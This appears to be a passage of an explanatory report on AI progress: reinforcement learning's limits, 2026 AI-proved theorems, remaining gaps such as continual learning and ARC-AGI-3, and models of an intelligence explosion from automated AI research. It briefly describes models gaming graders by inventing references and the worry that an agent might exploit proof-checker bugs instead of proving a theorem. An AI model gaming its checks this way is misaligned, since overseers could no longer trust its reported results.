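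The reinforcement-trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the AIME, an American competition, from 2024, the base and trained versions of one model both solved the same 19 when they had many attempts. The base model also solved four that the trained version missed, while the trained version solved none that the base model missed.

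A hypothetical example shows how training can produce this pattern. A base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving any problem on each try, while a trained model always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. With one try per problem, the base model scores 2 per cent and the trained model 60 per cent. With 256 tries, where one success is enough, the base model scores 99 per cent and the trained model still scores 60. Training has made the model far more reliable on a single try but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

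Some of the base models' successes after many attempts could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read samples of the reasoning on the hardest problems and found valid arguments for most of them, so luck isn't the whole explanation. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also right. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even at 1,024 attempts. Another AI model judged the reasoning, so this result depends on that model's accuracy.

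*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested longer and more varied training. A small model trained for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles, learned to solve some tasks on which it had previously failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. But on some mathematics problems that it already handled well, training narrowed what it could solve, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

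The cleanest test used skills that no model could have picked up from the internet. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented text-processing functions with meaningless names and taught a model each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions. The model got better at combining three or more, which it had never practised, so it had gained a new ability to combine functions it already knew. Training on worked examples of the same problems did not have this effect.

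Besides, "more reliable" and "newly able" are hard to tell apart on long problems, because mistakes compound, as they did in the 50-step task. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, a model completes a 10,000-step proof about once in 22,000 tries. At 99 per cent, its chance is about 2 in 10⁴⁴, so a base model that could find the proof "given enough attempts" would not find it in the lifetime of the universe. Yue and colleagues showed that some early reinforcement learning mostly brought out abilities the base model already had, on problems short enough for repeated sampling to work. Their results do not establish a limit for longer training or longer problems.

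### The supply of text

Pretraining needs text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for quality and for training on the same text more than once. It projects that developers will have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. The largest model in the earlier scaling table, with 7 trillion parameters, would need 140 trillion tokens. A model ten times as large would need 1,400 trillion, more than four times the stock.

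The same scaling formula suggests that the shortage matters less than it seems to. With 300 trillion tokens, limited text adds only about 0.04 to the loss, on top of the 1.69 that no amount of data can remove, so more text would improve average prediction very little. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the formula, and a good average can hide gaps in rare knowledge. For example, the way an unusual disease develops may be described in so few documents that the model never learns it properly.

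Developers can also train models on text that other models wrote, but mistakes might build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before. Rare cases disappeared first, and eventually the output became nonsense. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models did not collapse when synthetic text was added to the original human text instead of replacing it.

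Avoiding collapse isn't enough to make a model better, though. Synthetic data helps most when something outside the model checks it. A valid proof is good training material whoever wrote it, and the checker adds information the model didn't have about which of its attempts worked. AlphaGo Zero's games were synthetic data of this sort. No comparable check exists for a biography or a plan for a hospital, so the limited supply of text may still hold back progress in subjects that depend on human records and have no reliable test.

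### The mathematics of autumn 2026

By late 2026, there was better evidence about the limits of these methods than small experiments could offer. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI wrote the whole result in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, a proof is code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results.

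On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they form 372 groups of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about one problem in eleven led to something worth publishing. Almost every result came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot.

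Many of the manuscripts, but not all, came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Retraction Watch reported that month that OpenAI had withdrawn three of them because of a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). The total of 722 is therefore a less reliable measure of success than the number with checked proofs.

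Later that month, OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture says that a wave can't stay sharply focused for long, so it is much milder at a typical moment than at its worst. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the model proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October. The proof used a new auxiliary equation, and a Lean version followed the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Mathematicians had not proved the three-dimensional case of that conjecture until 2025.

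The same announcement included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most experts believed. The hypothesis is that, for a basic problem in logic, the time any algorithm needs in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers had assumed it. OpenAI's system found the disproof, which was again checked in Lean. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only repeat human opinion, because nearly everything people had written on the subject favored the hypothesis.

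On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, within four hours of each other. The problem compares two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up a product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column, and Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that they differ only in their plus and minus signs. A 30-by-30 determinant takes tens of thousands of operations, while the best known methods for a permanent of the same size take tens of billions.

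In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no arrangement of additions and multiplications gives a shortcut for computing the permanent. The new proofs confirm this by showing that the number of operations must eventually outgrow every fixed power of the table's size. For more than forty years before that, the best lower bound for an m-by-m table was about m² log m, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long with 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. According to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026), the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thinks they go far beyond earlier techniques. The proofs do not settle the better-known P versus NP problem, because ordinary computers can do things with strings of bits that sums and products can't.

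The most famous result had come three days earlier. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of a certain function, apart from some obvious ones, lies on a single line. It limits how far the primes can stray from their expected pattern. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the standard estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million. Anyone can check that case by counting, but the hypothesis gives a similar guarantee for numbers of any size.

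Nobody could read that much code quickly, so the checking was mostly mechanical. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that the code proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. Experts had examined the statement well before anyone had a proof, since it was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

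Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had found several bugs in proof checkers that year, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. He has not seen an agent try this without being told to. His own checker, which the communities used on the Riemann proof alongside several others, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false result.

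*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, which credits both him and Claude. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took about six weeks, counting from the OpenAI result that begins his timeline. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been writing a separate 940-page proof without AI, but it was unfinished and had known problems. People may have been closer to a proof than anyone outside a small group realised.

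### From theorems to other thinking

Together, these results rule out a ceiling at human level in mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the designs of their internal models secret, so they may have changed the architecture in ways outsiders don't know about. Even so, the systems with these abilities are large language models trained with the methods described above, not programs built for number theory.

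The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees about how much this means. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he argues that a brilliant mathematician steered the project, and that it relied on Lean and on Mathlib's two million lines of formal mathematics, which have no equivalent in medicine or business. He compares it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 and led to little else.

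His point about steering applies to the Riemann proof but not to the October manuscripts, nearly all of which came from one prompt each. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak. Deep Blue was a set of rules and a fast search that could only play chess, whereas the models behind the new proofs also write software and answer medical questions. His point about checking is much stronger. A general model's best abilities can still come from the few subjects where its answers could be checked millions of times during training. Epoch AI found that the measures of general ability that sped up after 2024 also lean towards mathematics and programming.

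Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, draws much the same line as Marcus but is far more worried. He thinks the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the opposite possibility, that models solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

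Much depends on how quickly and cheaply ideas can be tested. Suppose a model finds a good idea once in 1,000 tries. If checking an idea takes a second, finding a good one takes about 17 minutes. If each check is a week-long laboratory experiment and they run one at a time, it takes about 19 years. Running experiments in parallel helps, but it takes money and equipment. Proofs are the easiest to check, followed by programs with good tests. Drug candidates are slow to test, and the effects of a new law may be unclear for decades. AI research falls in the middle, because a new training method has a measurable result but a fair trial may need a large and expensive training run.

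Thinking also involves more than passing tests. People chose the 4,000 problems that OpenAI's model attempted, and mathematicians still have to work out what the answers mean. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. A fully superhuman AI would also have to choose good problems, explain its results, and do long tasks, physical tasks and tasks whose results can't be checked, where today's systems are weaker. Nothing in the theory of transformers rules this out, but most of this work has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically.

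## What do today's systems still do worse than people?

Most jobs have no automatic checker like Lean, and people learn them in ways that current models can't easily copy. An accountant gets to know a client over several years, picks up a new form after seeing one or two completed, and can usually tell when a report is bad even if it breaks no rule. Several well-known researchers think these kinds of learning are the main thing AI lacks. They disagree about whether engineers can add them to today's models or will have to build a different kind of system.

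### Learning on the job

A model that has worked for a company for six months usually has the same parameters as on its first day. Anything it has learned since then must be in its context (the text it can use at that moment) or in files it can open. A person reading at ordinary speed reads about 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens, in an eight-hour day, so a context of a million tokens holds about six working days of reading. When the context fills up, the surrounding software can replace the older parts with a summary (compaction). Details left out of the summary are lost unless the agent has saved them in a file.

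In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone through notes passed from one student to the next. Each student plays until the first mistake and then has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying to play. This won't work however good the notes are, because players can't put most of their skill into words.

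Developers could keep training a model while it works, but this can damage its existing skills because many skills share the same parameters. Training on a company's invoices, for example, adjusts each parameter to reduce errors on invoices, even if that makes the model's French worse. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old training data with the new reduces it but adds computation to every update. The developer would also have to check each customer's altered copy for safety.

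Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks this forgetting is "totally curable". He has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's autumn 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations for as long as it runs. If they are right, a model with fixed parameters will always fall behind, however large it is. Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

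His proposed fix draws on an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units to random values so that the network always has fresh units to learn with. Sutton's group developed the algorithm for a related problem, in which networks that train for a long time get worse at learning anything new. A leading language model that kept learning while in use for a year, without losing its old skills, would be much stronger evidence.

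As a slow substitute, developers release a new model every few months, trained partly on what they learned from the last one. This improves the model for everybody but doesn't teach it how a particular office works.

### Games without instructions

François Chollet built the best-known tests of how well AI learns unfamiliar tasks. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so a model can know a great deal without being very intelligent. He thinks the focus on ever-larger models blurred the difference between memorised skills and general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

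His latest test is a set of puzzle games, which the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys to press or cells to click. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on first contact. The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with a typical person who finished it:

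level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it scores 25 per cent, and if it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. An AI that beats people gets a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. A model could get that score by matching people on the first level of one game in thirteen and failing everything else.

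Scores have since risen very quickly. The figures below are all for games that the foundation keeps private. They come from *ARC-AGI-3*, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol comes instead from a scorecard that the forum user intenex quotes.

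| Results from 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Developer's memory setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The developer's setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and compacts it when it gets long. The model's parameters are the same in both setups, so the gap between the columns shows how much its score drops when it has to rely on its own notes. In July, OpenAI found that turning on these two settings tripled GPT-5.6's scores (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

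*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the 99.9 per cent score to this surrounding software, or harness. But GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored only about 30 per cent with similar software, so most of the rise from Sol to Astra must come from the model. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

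Chollet had expected a leading model to take about a year to master the games, but it took six months. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that this led him to forecast an earlier date for AGI.

Even cheap systems now do well with memory kept in files. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an openly available model offline on a single graphics card. Each agent saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, then reopened them when its context ran out. Without any training on the test games, this system scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. The best AI system in a July 2025 preview scored 12.58 per cent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), though the comparison is rough because the preview used fewer games.

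ARC-AGI-3's games are meant to take people about twenty minutes. On tasks of that length, long contexts and files are quickly closing the gap between AI systems and people. But learning the saxophone or learning to run a department takes years, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether notes will still be enough after months of work, which was Patel's concern.

### Learning from few examples

By about age 13, a child has heard about 100 million words. DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on roughly a trillion, ten thousand times as many. One reason models need so much more text is that each training step changes the parameters only slightly, since a large change could disrupt what the model has already learned. A fact therefore usually has to appear many times in the training data before the model retains it. Models learn much faster from their context, where one worked example can change the next answer,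 but they lose what they learned there once the context is gone.

Yann LeCun thinks text is the wrong thing for the models to learn from. Children learn how objects behave mostly by watching and touching them, and text describes little of this because readers already know it. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a network that predicts an abstract description of what will happen next and ignores details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. The system would plan by predicting the results of different actions and choosing the best. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build such systems at his own company. The best evidence for his approach is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. It trained on more than a million hours of video, then needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to learn to pick up and move objects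 in laboratories that weren't in its training data.

A transformer can also learn from very little data if the subject is narrow enough. In Chollet's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one into the other. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand such puzzles. The training also used the test puzzles, with their answers hidden, so here the parameters do adapt to the task at hand. The model scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, has since reached 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The best score on that test by a competition entry of any kind rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in December 2026, while the average person scores 60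 per cent.

Developers can make up for slow learning with more data where text or easily made puzzles are plentiful. This is harder for robots, because somebody has to record the data. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer explains that a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times before a model can learn it. A human apprentice would need far fewer demonstrations. Even so, robots beat his test within months, and he says he "wildly underestimated" what they could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch.

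Language models can direct a robot but mostly can't move its body. Anthropic found that they usually failed when they had to control the joints directly, and did much better when they supervised an already trained controller. At the time, leading models couldn't control a humanoid robot without such a controller, and they had trouble with some other robot bodies too. But newer models were already much better at adjusting their strategies and at turning images and other sensor readings into suitable actions. Ege Erdil, a researcher who doesn't expect full automation until around 2040, nevertheless predicts in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

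### Work that no computer can mark

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at whatever can be graded. If a computer can't check the answer, developers ask people to rate it or have another model grade it against written criteria. The trained model then gets better at satisfying the grader, including where the grader is wrong. For example, a grader that counts the references in a report without opening them will reward invented references as much as real ones.

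Chollet and his colleagues argue in *ARC-AGI-3* that the main limit on current reasoning models is that they can automate a field only if pretraining covered it well and the field offers exact feedback on what is correct. Human reasoning, they say, doesn't depend on knowledge of a field in this way. Gary Marcus made much the same point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where he called the model impressive but predicted many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

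Paid freelance work directly tests this limit. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. The average project had taken about 29 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and people then judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's, because no program can judge an animated advertisement or a floor plan in this way.

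In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the 240 projects, or about 6. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is only a baseline. But neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Hong assessed them about a year later.

A client who can't tell good work from bad would have to pay somebody to check the agent's work. The index also leaves out much of what makes judgement difficult, because every project comes with a written brief and somebody has already decided it is worth doing. METR's evaluation-design task left that decision to the models, and none of their designs was useful.

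### Lags and walls

AI researchers have often overcome obstacles that looked fundamental. In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that computers struggled for decades to tell a cat from a car until the neural network AlexNet transformed the field in 2012. AI succeeded at Go in 2016 and at writing fluent text in 2020. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a current weakness in the long-term memory and planning needed to play Pokémon, which AI was still struggling with in July 2025. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed.

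But the same model scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so engineers may have been fixing one task at a time. Sublime gives the older example of DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat top players of the video game StarCraft II but at first could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew. Even a human beginner can cope with a new map. More recently, researchers built a harness for Claude Opus 4.6 around three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The harness raised the model's score on one other game from zero to 97.1 per cent but left it at zero on another.

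High scores on new puzzles can also come from practice on similar ones. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC test, the model used the correct number code for the colours, although its instructions hadn't mentioned the code or named the test. Its training data probably included a lot of ARC material. Developers could similarly have trained models on thousands of generated games resembling those in ARC-AGI-3, which would make the private games more familiar to the models than they seem.

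ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to release in early 2027, should help to settle this. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. The first scores will be the most informative because no one will have been able to train for it yet. If models start near zero again, as they did in March 2026, the fixes have probably been specific to each test. A first score of 30 or 40 per cent would suggest that models have become better at learning in general.

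The evidence so far suggests that AI has nearly caught up with people at exploring unfamiliar games. It is probably catching up too, but more slowly, at judgement in work that can't be checked automatically, since METR rates newer models higher at designing evaluations than models from a year earlier. Learning from few examples is still a weakness, but it holds AI back mainly where data is scarce or expensive, as in robotics. Learning over months is the weakness most likely to be a lasting limit, because companies keep a model's parameters fixed while it is in use, and nobody has shown that notes can replace years of practice. That limit would apply only to models used in this way. The mathematics of deep learning doesn't rule out a network that learns after deployment, and Sutton's company is trying to build one.

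Whether current methods could lead to that fix is more disputed. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, argues in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that AI will make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Patel used to be closer to this view, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he announced that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, because AI needs to be good at only one job, AI research, to start removing its other weaknesses. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still said that missing learning abilities make models less productive, and that people who think GPT-6 can take over all office work are "totally wrong".

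## How could AI that does AI research set off an explosion?

Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 relies on a modern version of Good's intelligence explosion. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Economists and AI researchers have since turned the idea into equations, which show that an explosion might not follow, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, or each new model could take too long to train.

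### Once round the loop

Suppose a company wants its models to do the same work with less computing power. An AI agent reads the results of earlier experiments and proposes a change, perhaps a more efficient way of handling long texts. Other agents write the code and train two small models, one with the change and one without. If the change helps, they repeat the test at larger sizes to see whether it still helps. The company then trains its next model with the changes that pass.

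The new model also does AI research. If it needs half as much computation, chips that ran 100,000 copies of the old model can run 200,000 copies of the new one. If it is also better at research, each copy gets more done. These copies then look for the next improvement.

Better algorithms could let the same chips run more AI researchers, whereas they don't increase the number of human researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. With research fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains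 would multiply the AI workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

A feedback loop doesn't have to cause an explosion, however. Engineers have long used better chips to design still better ones, and Hanson told Yudkowsky that an economy full of such loops usually grows at a steady rate. An explosion requires each improvement to speed up the next by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that a company's AI progress keeps speeding up even if it adds no people or chips.

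### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could also improve the chips it runs on or build more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a separate feedback loop for each and gives very rough estimates of the possible gains.

| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Work on algorithms, training data and training methods | About 3 months to train a leading model | 10 trillion times |
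| Chip design | Research at chip designers, chip makers and their suppliers | Many months to bring a new technology into factories and make enough chips | A further million times |
| Chip production | Building and running the factories, with robots | Years to build a factory | A further 100,000 times |

The gains are measured in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the improvement from better algorithms. By Davidson and colleagues' rule of thumb, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced a jump in ability about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

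They expect AI to take over software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies have records of their own work to train on. Training data for chip design is harder to get, because much of the knowledge is held at other companies, where experts pass it on to apprentices. Chip production would come last because it needs capable robots.

Only the software loop can repeat several times in a year, so a fast takeoff would have to come mainly from software. But the software loop is also the least certain to keep accelerating, because doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of useful ideas they find. In chip production, by contrast, twice as many robots can build about twice as many new robots, and any improvement in their design adds to that.

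Money creates another loop, because better AI earns more income, which the company can spend on chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't do that, but the result shows how loops that are too weak to cause an explosion on their own can do so by reinforcing one another.

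### The growth equation

Most models of the software loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the exponents λ and β.

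The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the researchers would double the speed of progress. In practice, some try the same ideas, and others have to wait for a colleague's result. With λ = 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress only 52 per cent faster.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress at a company with a fixed human staff would slow down because the staff would already have made the easier discoveries. With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would cut the percentage growth rate by 29 per cent. Jones attributes the continued growth of technology as a whole to the world adding researchers.

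AI can add researchers without hiring anyone. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power available to run it, C, multiplied by its efficiency:

L = C · A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β) if the number of chips stays fixed. As the software improves, this rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

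Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. If r is 1.2, one doubling of effort produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency, which supply more than enough AI labour for the next doubling of effort. If r is 0.8, it produces only 0.8 doublings of efficiency, which supply too little labour, so progress slows.

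In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, rather than for the ratio λ/β. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but they generally differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the ratio is 3 and Ord's exponent is 1.4.

Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into links, which shows how one weak link can hold it back. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in algorithms makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and AI that is 1 per cent more capable speeds up research by 0.8 per cent. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.8 gives 0.4, which replaces λ. If β is 0.5, progress slows even though AI does all the research and keeps improving.

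### Three cases

Under Jones's equation with AI labour, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes 4 months. At a constant pace, ten doublings would take 40 months, and efficiency would be 8 times its starting level after a year.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Efficiency after one year |
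|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 7.5 months | 56 months | 7 times |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 2.1 months | 30 months | 9 times |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 24% shorter | 10 days | 15 months | 26 times |

With r = 1.2, the loop meets the condition for an explosion, but ten doublings of efficiency take two and a half years. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain, about the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the gap between human-level and superhuman AI is at least that large, this is not a fast takeoff. The first year also gives little warning, since efficiency rises ninefold when r is 1.2 and sevenfold when it is 0.8, and only a quite precise measurement could tell these apart.

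The starting speed can matter more than r. If automating research made everything happen ten times as fast, the first doubling of efficiency would take about 12 days. Even with r = 0.8, ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take less than six months, although the loop would be slowing throughout. An r above 1 is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a fast takeoff.

The research organisation Forethought estimated this initial speed-up in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It imagined replacing every human researcher with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, the faster thinking multiplies the pace of software progress by 5.5 and the extra copies multiply it by 2.8, for a combined speed-up of about 15 times. The copies help less because they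 duplicate one another's work. Forethought's final estimate was lower, with a median of 8 times and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest discoveries by then.

### Why r may fall

The cases above keep λ and β fixed, but they are unlikely to stay fixed in real research. Software can't improve forever, because hardware limits what any program can do. Forethought therefore lowers r a little with each doubling, until it reaches zero when software can't improve any further. An r that starts at 1.2 falls below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress then slows down.

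Progress can also stall because AI is good at only part of the job. Suppose running a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if it makes that step free, the total cost falls by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve limit it.

The economist Phil Trammell objects to treating λ as a constant. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he points out that a fixed λ implies a large enough workforce could make progress at any speed. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to make changes, test them and try again. AI experiments are limited in the same way, since much of a training run consists of calculations that need the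 results of earlier ones.

Trammell thinks the outcome depends on how quickly tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they keep up with the growing AI workforce, the usual prediction of an explosion still holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If they improve much more slowly, automation speeds up growth, but growth doesn't keep accelerating. AIs that do research should at least start with an advantage, because copies can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, with a time limit, to see when extra agents stop helping.

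### Growth without an asymptote

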